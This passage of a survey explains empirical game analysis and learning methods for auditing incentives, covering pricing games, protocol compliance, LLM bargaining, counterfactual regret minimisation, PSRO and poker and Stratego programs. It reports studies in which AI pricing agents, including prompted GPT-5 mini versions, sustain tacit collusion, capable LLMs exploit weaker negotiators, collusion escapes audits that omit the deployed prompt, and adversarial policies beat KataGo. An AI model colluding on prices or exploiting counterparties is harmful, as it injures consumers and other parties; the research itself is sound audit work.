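The new strategy earns 31 against copying, so two copying sellers are no longer in equilibrium. Two sellers that both go low in the last round are in equilibrium, earning 29 each. But a seller that goes low in the last two rounds would earn 30 against them, so adding that strategy breaks this equilibrium too. If the analyst keeps adding strategies that go low one round earlier, each addition breaks the previous equilibrium with high prices. After the last addition, the only equilibrium without randomising is for both sellers to play "always low".

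An auditor could therefore report that the market rewards low prices, high prices in every round, or high prices in nearly every round, depending on when the search stopped. The result also depends on ε, because each of these deviations gains exactly 1 over ten rounds. With ε = 1, two copying sellers are in an approximate equilibrium no matter how many strategies the analyst adds.

A strategy belongs in the table if the real agents could use it. A seller that doesn't know when the market will close, for example, cannot plan to charge a low price in the last round. An auditor who leaves such strategies out is assuming that the sellers don't know the closing time, and needs evidence for that.

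Adding strategies to the table can raise a profile's deviation gain but never lower it. One profitable deviation therefore shows that a profile is not an equilibrium, barring errors in the estimated payoffs. If no profitable deviation is found, that shows only that none of the strategies tried would be profitable.

### Running only part of the table

Even a restricted table may be too big to fill, as with the twenty agents and five strategies described earlier. But to check one profile in which nobody randomises, the analyst only has to simulate that profile and the ones in which a single agent switches strategy. Each of the twenty agents has four alternatives, so that makes 81 profiles. Checking a profile in which agents randomise requires simulating more profiles, because the analyst has to cover every combination of strategies the agents might draw.

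The analyst still has to find a profile worth checking. One method records the largest gain from deviating found so far for each profile it has run. It then picks the profile with the smallest recorded gain and tests another deviation from it. Wellman and colleagues report that this usually finds and confirms a good approximate equilibrium after exploring a small fraction of the table.

There is no such guarantee in the worst case. Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game can require running every profile. A very rough equilibrium requires far fewer. The analyst can choose any strategy for player 1, find player 2's best response to it, and then find player 1's best response to that. If player 1 plays each of its two strategies with equal probability, each player plays a best response at least half the time. With payoffs between 0 and 1, neither can gain more than 0.5 by deviating.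 If each player has 1,000 strategies, this takes only 1,999 of the million profiles.

### An early incentive audit

In *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013) used the loop to check whether the owners of computers on a network would choose to follow a security protocol. Under *introduction-based routing*, a computer can connect to another only if a third party with connections to both introduces them. Each computer keeps reputation scores for its contacts, lowers them when it receives reports of misbehaviour, and passes those reports on. The designers had shown in simulations that the network resists attacks well if every honest computer complies. But a computer that complies may lose useful traffic when it turns down a connection.

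A strategy in this study was a list of settings, such as the reputation a contact needs before a computer will accept an introduction. The researchers labelled one range of settings compliant and the rest non-compliant. They started with the designers' recommended settings and a careless policy that introduces and accepts everyone.

The simulated networks contained clients, servers, internet providers that introduce them, and a few central computers that link the providers. Attackers followed a fixed rule. Each picked a target, and 5% of the messages it sent there were attacks. The target detected 90% of these, and 30% of the undetected ones succeeded. A run of the largest network involved about 3.2 million messages and took around ten minutes. Nobody could solve a game with thousands of players, so each player stood for many computers, which reduced the game to six or eight players.

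They focused the search on compliance. They took the most compliant equilibrium found so far and looked for non-compliant strategies that would beat it. Then they took the least compliant equilibrium and looked for compliant strategies that would beat that. Each search made small changes to the current settings, simulated the results, and continued from the best ones. The study took a year and more than three million simulations.

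| Computers in network | Targets of attacks | Approximate equilibria reported | Share of computers complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,956 | Servers | 11 | 1% to 99% |
| 633 | Clients and servers | 13 | 97% to almost 100% |
| 2,045 | Clients and servers | 1 | 97% |

Deviation gains in these equilibria were at most 10, while payoffs were generally above 100,000. In the largest network, the servers complied in all 11 equilibria, always using a strategy the search had found, which did better than the designers' own. Clients in that network faced no attacks and had little to gain or lose by complying. Clients make up nearly all the computers, which explains the wide range in the table. In the 633-computer network, where clients were also targets, both clients and servers complied in every equilibrium.

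The third network is harder to interpret. Its clients complied, but its servers did not, even though they were under attack. The servers' strategy was close to the boundary of what the researchers had labelled compliant, and a compliant alternative would have earned only 22 less. As in the ten-round pricing game, the result also depended on one added strategy, here a client strategy that the search added in its 33rd and final round. Without it, the only equilibrium had everyone complying except the internet providers.

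Full compliance was not an equilibrium in any network. The researchers suggest that once enough computers comply, the others are safe without doing so. They recommend stronger incentives for the intermediaries, which are not targets themselves. The designers could therefore learn from the study whose incentives to strengthen, but not how many clients would comply in the largest network.

### Bargaining between language models

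The same method works when the strategies are AI models. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) estimates a game between language models that negotiate over how to divide items each side values differently. If A values a book at 8 and a hat at 2, and B values them the other way round, both get 8 when each takes its favourite. An agent that demands both items gets 10 if the other gives in but may get nothing if the other refuses, so the best approach depends on the opponent.

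Each row in this table is a *meta-strategy*. The model receives a prompt describing the situation and generates its own negotiating strategy. The researchers don't have to describe that strategy, because they only need to measure what each model earns against each of the others. They then find the equilibria of the *meta-game*, in which each player chooses which model to use.

An equilibrium can rank models differently from a leaderboard because it counts only the opponents that agents have reason to use. A leaderboard typically averages a model's results against all opponents, including weak ones that nobody would choose.

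An auditor cannot assume that a payoff table of this kind, built for one generation of models, will hold for the next. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, with up to ten agents, in three kinds of negotiation. More capable models reached deals with a higher total value but also took more from weaker opponents, so a more capable agent will not necessarily leave both sides better off. The change from fair to exploitative play occurs within the range of current leading models. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results.

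*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses records of about 80,000 games between 13 language models to show that a new model can matter even if nobody uses it. In the paper's meta-game, Alice and Bob each pick a model to act for them in bargaining, trade or persuasion. A regulator aiming for either fairness or efficiency sets the rules, such as the number of rounds and whether messages are allowed.

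In one example, Alice and Bob start with four models and earn 0.49 and 0.50, which gives a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that give a score of 0.990. Neither side then uses the new model, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

The researchers compared outcomes before and after the release of a new model more than 50,000 times. In many of these comparisons one side gained and the other lost, and in up to about three in ten of those cases neither side used the new model. This share grew when the regulator could ban one model, rising from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining with a fairness goal. After 43% to 53% of all releases, the old rules were no longer the best ones. These rates come from benchmark games with two agents and may be different in real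 markets. But they give auditors a reason to repeat an analysis whenever a relevant model becomes available, without waiting to see whether anyone adopts it.

### Pricing agents with limited time

Earlier experiments left it unclear whether pricing algorithms would learn to collude in practice. In a study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, two algorithms needed about 1.5 million rounds to do so, or about 43 years at one price change every 15 minutes. The algorithms also had identical settings and had learned together. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) instead trained agents in advance and then matched them with unfamiliar opponents for at most 10,000 rounds, a little over three months at the same pace.

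Two sellers repeatedly chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. The researchers measured the outcome with a *collusion index*:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0% under full competition and 100% under full collusion. In the ten-round game above, two copying sellers would score 100%, and two that charge the low price in the last round would score 90%.

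The first family of agents used *Q-learning*. Each agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each price, given both sellers' last prices, and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. The researchers trained 500 pairs and measured how well each agent did with its training partner and how well it held up against an opponent that plays a best response to it. They used these results to sort the agents into three groups: fairly competitive agents, collusive agents that are easy to exploit, and collusive agents that are robust.

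All but one row of the payoff table combines one of these groups with a speed of learning during the test. The remaining row is for agents that start with random estimates. The researchers repeatedly drew an agent for each row and ran every pairing from many starting prices, with 4,000 runs per pairing. They never matched an agent with its own training partner.

They also tested two other families of agents. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) agents take each price's average profit so far, add a bonus if they have seldom tried that price, and choose the price with the highest total. The language-model agents were versions of GPT-5 mini that differed in their instructions and in the records of earlier play in their prompts. To limit costs, the tests of these language-model agents used only four prices, 50 rounds and 40 runs per pairing.

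| Agents | Profit per round in equilibrium | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, equal costs, no randomising | 0.28 each | 50% |
| Q-learning, equal costs, randomising | 0.26 each | 33% |
| UCB, equal costs | 0.30 each | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini, equal costs | 0.31 each | 75% |
| Q-learning, unequal costs | 0.19 and 0.36 | 27% |

With equal costs, competitive profit is 0.22 and monopoly profit is 0.34. The index values in the table are calculated from average profits over the whole test, including the early rounds when the agents were still adjusting to each other. They could be wrong by several points because the published profits have only two decimal places. Luo and colleagues report a higher figure for the equilibrium in the first row, about 70%, using a running average over 100 rounds.

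All three families therefore have an equilibrium with substantial collusion when costs are equal. In that equilibrium, neither seller could do better by switching to another strategy in the table, even though the agents had not trained together.

Unequal costs weakened collusion among the Q-learning agents. When one seller's unit cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, the lower-cost seller did best with a competitive policy because it had more to gain from undercutting. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists, but their profit figures show that it fell sharply without disappearing completely. The lower-cost seller earned 0.36, compared with a competitive profit of 0.31, and its rival earned 0.19, compared with 0.17. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 75.9% even when one seller's costs were twice the other's. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact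 that their sellers could choose their strategies, whereas Calvano's algorithms had to share the same settings.

Collusion among Q-learning agents also fell in shorter tests. With 3,000 rounds, the collusion index in equilibrium was about 20%, because agents had less time to recover from being exploited and did better with robust policies. It was about 25% when the table included agents whose initial estimates were pessimistic about cooperation. But agents that had trained together could exceed 80% with little or no further learning. The researchers suggest that auditors could treat this pattern as a sign of earlier coordination.

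Here too, the set of strategies affected the result. The random-start Q-learning agent did badly against most trained Q-learning agents and was not part of their equilibrium. When it was added to the UCB table, it entered the equilibrium with a probability of 0.48, because UCB agents collude readily but are easy to exploit. Average scores could also be misleading. In the table with both optimistic and pessimistic agents, against equilibrium opponents, the strategy with the best average against all opponents would have earned 0.010 less per round than the equilibrium strategies, almost a tenth of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

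The language models' behaviour depended heavily on their prompts. GPT-5 mini with no record of earlier play and no added instruction earned 0.23 against itself, close to the competitive profit. The two versions in the collusive equilibrium had prompts that included records of play against opponents that cooperate but are hard to exploit. One of them, which had a record of play against the copying strategy and an instruction to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it, could sometimes restore high prices after a long period of competition. An auditor who tested the model without its deployed prompt and history could therefore miss the collusion.

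### Sampling error

The payoffs in an empirical game are averages over a limited number of runs, so they contain some random error. The usual measure of this error is the *standard error*, the standard deviation of the payoff across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

Suppose demand in the ten-round pricing game varies at random, so that a seller's total has a standard deviation of 5. With 100 runs of each profile, each average has a standard error of 0.5, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.7. If going low in the last round appears to gain 1, the 95% confidence interval for the true gain runs from about −0.4 to 2.4, so the analyst can't tell whether copying is an equilibrium. With 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to about 0.6 to 1.4, and the deviation is clearly profitable.

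Even 10,000 runs may not be enough to measure small differences. In the auction example, three bidders that all bid 0.5 earn 36.8 each, and one that switched to 0.3 would earn 36.9. This 0.1 difference is the only evidence in the table that bidding 0.5 is not a second equilibrium. If a single run had a standard deviation of 30, the analyst would need about 700,000 runs of each profile to measure the difference to within 0.1.

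Analysts can reduce the noise by correcting for luck they can observe. For example, a bidder tends to earn more when it happens to place a high value on the items. Adjusting each result for these values leaves less random variation, so the same number of runs gives a more precise estimate. Statisticians call this method *control variates*.

Testing many deviations also produces false positives. If an analyst tests 80 unprofitable deviations and each has a 5% chance of looking profitable by luck, about four will. The analyst therefore needs a margin of error that holds for the whole table at once. If every estimated payoff is within η of the true one, the estimated gain from a deviation can be wrong by at most 2η, because it is the difference between two payoffs. So if no deviation appears to gain more than ε, none truly gains more than ε + 2η.

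A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a number of runs per profile that is always sufficient:

n = R² × ln(2K/δ) / (2η²)

Here R is the range of possible payoffs, K is the number of payoffs in the table, and δ is the accepted chance that any estimated payoff is off by more than η. Totals in the ten-round game lie between 10 and 40, so R is 30, and the table with three strategies has 18 payoffs. For η = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 47,000 runs of each profile. The earlier calculation gave only 1,000; the formula requires far more because it covers the whole table and assumes nothing about how much payoffs vary within their range. A table with a thousand times as many payoffs would need only about twice as many runs of each profile, but it would have many more profiles to run.

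Researchers often use simpler safeguards. For two of the networks in their routing study, Wellman and colleagues generally required 40 runs of a profile before considering it and 80 before confirming an equilibrium. For the third, they required only 20 and 40, which is another reason to give that result less weight. Luo and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for how much each strategy would lose against equilibrium opponents. With equal costs of 1, the intervals are at most ±0.0007 for Q-learning, but between ±0.006 and ±0.009 for the language models, which had a hundredth as many runs.

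This makes the exact form of the language-model equilibrium uncertain. Luo and colleagues list both collusive versions of GPT-5 mini as equilibrium strategies. Their average profits are 0.29 and 0.30 when each plays against itself, and 0.31 when they play against each other. If these averages were exact, the two sellers should use different versions, but the differences are too close to the margin of error to be sure. The evidence of collusion is much clearer, because all three profits are well above the competitive level of 0.22.

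A careful auditor would report, for example, that "with 95% confidence, no seller in this simulator could gain more than 0.5 by switching to any of these twelve strategies". More runs can reduce the 0.5 if it comes from sampling error, but they cannot reveal a profitable strategy outside the twelve. Finding one requires a better search, which analysts increasingly automate with deep learning.

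## The case for learning approximate equilibria

Learning algorithms find strategies by repeatedly playing a game against themselves and shifting towards whatever would have earned more. Unlike empirical game analysis, they don't require an analyst to list the strategies in advance.

The best evidence for this approach comes from poker. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so linear programming can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree is enormous. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) puts heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes, at about 10¹⁴ decision points. Learning algorithms have come very close to an equilibrium of that game, and later programs beat professionals at far larger ones. Advocates conclude that analysts often don't need an exact solution.

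### Regret matching

For each action, a player that uses *regret matching* keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by choosing that action in every past round, with the opponent's moves unchanged. In the next round, it chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.

Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors with Bob, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In the first round she picks rock at random and loses to Bob's paper. Paper would have earned her 0, or 1 more than she got, and scissors would have earned her 1, or 2 more. So in the second round she plays scissors with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3. Suppose she plays scissors and loses to rock.

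| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 (rock against paper) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 (scissors against rock) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Alice's average regret per round shrinks whatever Bob does, even though her probabilities may never converge. After T rounds it is at most Δ√n/√T, where Δ is the range of the payoffs and n is the number of actions. Here Δ is 2 and n is 3, so after 4,800 rounds her average regret is at most 0.05.

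### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A strategy for a game tree sets a choice at every information set, and there are far too many strategies to keep a regret total for each. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), introduced by Martin Zinkevich and colleagues in 2007, instead runs regret matching separately at each information set. This requires a payoff for each action, even at decisions that play may seldom reach. CFR takes the expected payoff after the action and multiplies it by the probability that chance and the other players would lead to that decision if the player were trying to reach it.

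A small bluffing game shows the steps. Alice and Bob each put 1 in the pot. Alice receives a strong or a weak card with equal probability, and only she sees it. If she checks, she wins 1 with a strong card and loses 1 with a weak one. If she bets, Bob can either fold and lose 1, or call. If he calls, Alice wins 2 with a strong card and loses 2 with a weak one.

On the first pass, both players choose each action with probability 1/2. With a weak card, checking is worth −1 to Alice and betting is worth −1/2. Her current mix is therefore worth −3/4, and betting would be 1/4 better. She gets a weak card half the time, so her regret is 1/8 for betting and −1/8 for checking. Her regrets are the same with a strong card. When Bob faces a bet, calling is worth 0 and folding is worth −1, so calling is 1/2 better than his current mix. Alice bets half the time, so his regret for calling is 1/4.

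On the second pass, Alice therefore bets with either card and Bob always calls. A bluff now loses 2, while checking would lose 1, so her total regret for checking with a weak card rises to 3/8. Her total regret for betting with one stays at 1/8, so on the third pass she bluffs with a weak card a quarter of the time.

Over many passes, the players' average strategies approach the equilibrium, in which Alice bets with every strong card and a third of her weak ones, and Bob calls two thirds of her bets. CFR outputs the average because the strategies on any single pass may be far from the equilibrium. In longer games, the average for each decision gives more weight to passes on which the player's own earlier choices made that decision more likely to arise (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*).

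### The guarantee and where it stops

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets at its information sets. After T passes this gives:

average regret ≤ Δ × I × √n / √T

Here I is the number of the player's information sets and n is the largest number of actions available at any one of them. For Alice in the bluffing game, Δ is 4 and both I and n are 2, so about 1.3 million passes guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01. CFR usually needs far fewer passes. Timbers and colleagues report that a variant called CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero, came within about 10⁻⁵ of equilibrium after 1,000 passes of Leduc hold'em, a test game with six cards.

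In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Suppose Alice's average payoff over the record is v, so Bob's is −v. Alice's best fixed strategy against Bob's average strategy would earn v plus her average regret, and Bob's best fixed strategy against Alice's average strategy would earn −v plus his. These two payoffs add up to the sum of the average regrets. When both play their average strategies, their payoffs sum to zero, so the amounts they could gain by deviating also add up to the sum of the average regrets. If each average regret is 0.05, neither player can gain more than 0.1 by deviating.

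The argument fails when payoffs are not opposed. Suppose the two drivers from the traffic-light example take turns going. Each averages 1/2, while always stopping would have earned 0 and always going −2 (the average of 1 for going alone and −5 for a crash), so neither has any regret. But each driver's average strategy is to go half the time. If both did that independently, they would average −1 each, and either could gain 1 by always stopping.

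The drivers' joint record is still a correlated equilibrium, the same one that a traffic light produces. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a general version of this in 1997, and *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) restates it for any number of players and any payoffs. The joint record of play is an approximate correlated equilibrium, and its ε is the largest average swap regret of any player. Swap regret is what a player would have gained by using the best rule for replacing each action with another. Learning therefore has a guarantee in general games too, but for a weaker kind of equilibrium, and the theorem does not predict which one the players will reach.

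### Neural networks in place of tables

CFR stores a total for every action at every information set. This is impossible for heads-up no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet and the game has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Early programs treated similar hands as identical, allowed only a few bet sizes, and solved the smaller game that remained.

The resulting strategies could be very weak in the full game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested leading programs, including those that came second and third in that year's computer poker competition. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Against a worst-case opponent, all the programs tested could lose more than that, and those that merged similar hands could lose more than 3 big blinds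 per hand.

A neural network can replace the table by estimating values or action probabilities from the features of a situation. It can handle situations that never came up in training, because it generalises from similar ones. But the CFR guarantee no longer holds as stated, because it assumes exact totals and a network's estimates contain errors of unknown size.

### Re-solving during play

Between moves, a program can also compute a better strategy for the part of the game it has reached. A chess program can do this from the current position alone, because both players see the whole board. In a game with hidden information, the right choice also depends on what the players would have done in parts of the game they did not reach.

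Bob's decision after a bet shows the problem. In equilibrium, three quarters of Alice's bets come from strong cards, so calling and folding both cost Bob 1 on average. If he re-solves this decision in isolation and takes those odds as fixed, every strategy looks optimal, including always folding. But if he always folds, Alice can raise her average payoff from 1/3 to 1 by bluffing with every weak card, and if he always calls, she can raise it to 1/2 by never bluffing. Bob has to call exactly two thirds of the time, and that fraction depends on what Alice could get by checking, which the isolated problem leaves out.

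Poker programs deal with this by carrying over, for each hand the opponent might hold, the amount the opponent would earn with it under the strategy already computed. The new strategy must not let the opponent earn more with any hand. Here the limits are 5/3 for a strong card and −1 for a weak one. If Bob calls with probability c, betting earns Alice 1 + c with a strong card and 1 − 3c with a weak one. The first limit requires c to be at most 2/3 and the second requires it to be at least 2/3, so Bob calls with probability 2/3, as in the equilibrium.

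This works in Texas hold'em because a player can hold only 1,326 different hands. Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) identifies this growth in computation as the main obstacle to using the poker methods elsewhere.

### From poker to Stratego

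In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used CFR+ to compute a strategy for heads-up limit hold'em that loses less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand to a perfect opponent. They could check this because it was barely feasible to compute an exact best response. Two years later, DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em by re-solving during play. DeepStack used neural networks to estimate values beyond the part it was solving. Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands against four leading professionals.

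Pluribus followed in 2019, playing six-player no-limit hold'em. Against five professionals at a time, it won about 0.048 big blinds per hand over 10,000 hands. Its designers used similar self-play and search, but with six players neither method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even an equilibrium strategy would not guarantee success, because the players may follow strategies from different equilibria, as *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out. Pluribus therefore showed that learning can produce excellent play, but not that its deviation gain was small.

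Sokota and colleagues then extended learning to Stratego with a program, Ataraxos. They trained one network by self-play to choose moves and another to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves under each, and makes one more learning update for the current decision. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars, while an earlier industrial project had spent millions on computation without surpassing the best humans. The result is stronger evidence of robust play than a normal match would be, because Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in an opponent that did not adapt to him.

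Even simpler methods work for some games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a two-player strategy game with hidden information, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Policy-space response oracles

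Pricing and bargaining are seldom zero-sum, and analysts of such settings often combine learning with a payoff table. Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one way to do this, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), in 2017. The analyst solves the current payoff table as before, then holds the other players' equilibrium mixtures fixed and trains a best response to them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. The analyst adds the new strategy to the table and repeats the process. Wellman and colleagues credit PSRO with a large increase in interest in empirical games, because it automates the search for new strategies.

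In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the table starts with only "always rock". The best response is "always paper", which becomes the equilibrium once it is added to the table. The best response to that is "always scissors". With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy can do better against that mix.

If the analyst had stopped before adding scissors, "always paper" would have had a deviation gain of 0 within the table, even though scissors beats it. In a larger game, nobody knows how many profitable strategies are still missing from the table when the computing budget runs out. Brian Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that the original form of this procedure, with exact best responses, can need exponentially many cycles even in zero-sum games. PSRO may also stop too early because reinforcement learning fails to find a profitable strategy.

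Both problems affect audits of collusion. In the ten-round pricing game, training against sellers who cut their prices only in the last round should produce a seller who cuts a round earlier. If training fails to find that strategy, the analyst will wrongly report an equilibrium with high prices in nine of the ten rounds.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Researchers usually measure closeness to equilibrium by *exploitability*, the average of the players' deviation gains. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is how much the players' strategies lose on average to perfect opponents. The average can mislead an auditor when there are many agents. If one seller out of ten could gain 1 by deviating and the others could gain nothing, exploitability is 0.1, but the profile is an approximate equilibrium only if ε is at least 1.

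Computing exploitability exactly means finding each player's best response, which requires going through the whole game tree. When the tree is too large, an analyst can hold the other players' strategies fixed and train an agent to earn as much as possible against them. If the trained agent earns 5 more than the player's current strategy, the deviation gain is at least 5, apart from sampling error. The gain could be much larger, because a better-trained agent might find a more profitable strategy.

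Timbers and colleagues tested such a method on a simplified form of no-limit poker, against three very weak opponents for which they could calculate the exact answer. They compared it with Lisý and Bowling's *local best response* test, which looks only a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will call from then on. The figures below are in big blinds per game, summed over the two players' positions.

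| Opponent | Exact value | Learned best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of the possible gain against one of the opponents. An auditor would not have the exact values, but could run both methods and use the larger result, since both results are lower bounds on the possible gain.

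A search can also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues saved versions of a chess agent as they trained it. Their method learned to beat the version from 50,000 training steps, but not those from 100,000 steps or more. They suspect the learner never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The later versions may have had weaknesses that a learner with a better starting point would have found.

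Success against strong players cannot replace this measurement. KataGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games. The opponent was a weak Go player that won by leading KataGo into positions where KataGo made serious mistakes. Human experts learned to use the same attack, and it still worked after KataGo had trained against it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) treats attacks of this kind as lower bounds on exploitability, and KataGo's record before the attack was found did not indicate how large that bound would be.

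This is the main weakness of learning for an incentive audit. A trained deviation can prove that a pricing agent is passing up profit, for example by not undercutting a rival. But to show that high prices are an equilibrium, an auditor has to show that no seller could gain much by deviating, and a failed search cannot establish that. The auditor needs an upper bound on the gain. One such bound is what a player could gain if it also saw all hidden information, but this is often far too high. In the bluffing game, Bob can gain nothing against Alice's equilibrium strategy, but he could gain 1/2 if he saw her card. The bound also has to be calculated exactly, which may be infeasible in a large game.

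### Language models as best responders

Reinforcement learning may need millions of games to produce one best response, but a language model can propose one after reading the rules and a description of the opponents. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) first asked Llama-2-70B, now a very old model, for strategies in auctions and resource-allocation games, and its answers were easy to exploit. They then had the model respond repeatedly to its own earlier strategies and used simulated payoffs to refine the results. In one version, which followed PSRO, the model responded to the equilibrium of the strategies found so far. These loops produced stronger strategies that were harder to exploit.

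In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each best response as a computer program. The prompt contains the rules and either the code of the current opponents or a summary of it. If the program loses to the current mixture, the model gets the score and tries again. They tested the method in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs, most of which have patterns that a good player can exploit.

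| Method | Average score per match | Loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 |
| Code, revised after losses | 160 | 38 |
| Code, improved by an evolutionary search | 51 | 25 |

Playing at random would break even on average against every opponent, so none of these methods reached an equilibrium. The losses in the last column are again lower bounds, since an opponent outside the 43 might do better. The main advantage of this approach for an auditor is that people can read the code. A profitable deviation written as a commented program shows how an agent could exploit the others, which is hard to work out from the weights of a neural network.

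Strategies can also be plain text. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a strategy for each party to a negotiation or competitive game. In each round, it summarises every party's past strategies and writes a best response to the summaries of the other parties' strategies. Across 13 scenarios, the final strategies beat those from other prompting methods, both in tournaments and against opponents that adapted to exploit them. The method imitates *fictitious play*, an older procedure that provably converges in two-player zero-sum games. The proof assumes an exact mixture of past strategies and an exact best response, but the language model only approximates both.

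Language models can also prepare a game for a conventional solver. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a description of a game, identifies which situations each player cannot tell apart, and writes out the game tree. This could save an auditor a lot of work, but the solver's answer will be wrong if the model misreads what each player knows.

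### Equilibrium algorithms designed by AI

Li, Schultz and colleagues used language models to improve the solvers. Their system, AlphaEvolve, repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite parts of the CFR+ code and favoured versions that reached low exploitability on four small games. They compared the best version with seven existing algorithms on 18 games, including the original four. It had the lowest exploitability on 15. Its most important change was to leave the first 500 of 1,000 passes out of the average, because early strategies are poor.

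Some of these games have three or four players, where CFR has no guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium, but the new algorithm brought exploitability below 0.001 in three-player Leduc hold'em. The researchers calculated exploitability exactly, which avoids the weakness of a learned best response. But exact calculation limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 information sets, and they have no proof that the algorithm converges in other games.

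Other researchers have used AI to find algorithms with guarantees that hold for every game, but these guarantees are much weaker. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best previous polynomial-time algorithm for three players guaranteed an ε of about 0.6. Li, Li and Deng (2025), in *Discovering Expert-Level Nash Equilibrium Algorithms with Large Language Models*, gave a language model a set of building blocks, such as finding a best response or mixing two strategies. A separate program computed the ε that each proposed combination guarantees. After 11 rounds of feedback, the model found an algorithm that guarantees an ε of about 0.5.

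*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) presents a new algorithm, proposed by OpenAI's Codex, for the two-player problem. The algorithm adjusts both players' strategies to reduce the larger of their deviation gains until no small change helps, then mixes strategies found along the way to build a better profile. Codex also developed the proof that the algorithm guarantees about 0.3095. An earlier preprint had reported a guarantee only 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ below 1/3.

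For larger groups, *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) lowers the guaranteed ε for m players from 1 − 1/m to almost 1 − 1.587/m when m is large enough. If 100 players are enough, ε falls from 0.99 to about 0.984. An auditor could not use this guarantee, since almost any behaviour would pass. The low exploitability measured in small poker games is far more useful, but each result applies only to the game tested.

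### Many players with mixed interests

Most of the milestones above are in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Sokota and colleagues also set records in Hanabi, a card game in which two to five players share one score. There is less evidence for markets and negotiations, which combine shared and opposing interests.

The best-known success is in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its designers kept its strategy close to human play because an agent that learns only by playing copies of itself may not understand its partners' conventions. They did not show that Cicero was near an equilibrium, and the game is far too large to compute an exact best response.

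*DNQ* (2026) describes a method for games with any number of players that solves a small payoff table at each state the agents visit and trains a neural network on the results. Solving the full table at every state requires too much computation as the number of agents and actions grows, so the paper also tests an approximation based on pairs of agents. With ten agents and five actions each, a full table covers 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million, while tables for the 45 pairs cover only 1,125 in total. In markets, the approximation may miss incentives that depend on more than two firms at once. For example, if a cartel is profitable only when three sellers all join, payoffs built from separate pairs may not reveal it.

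## The case for testing each system's own records

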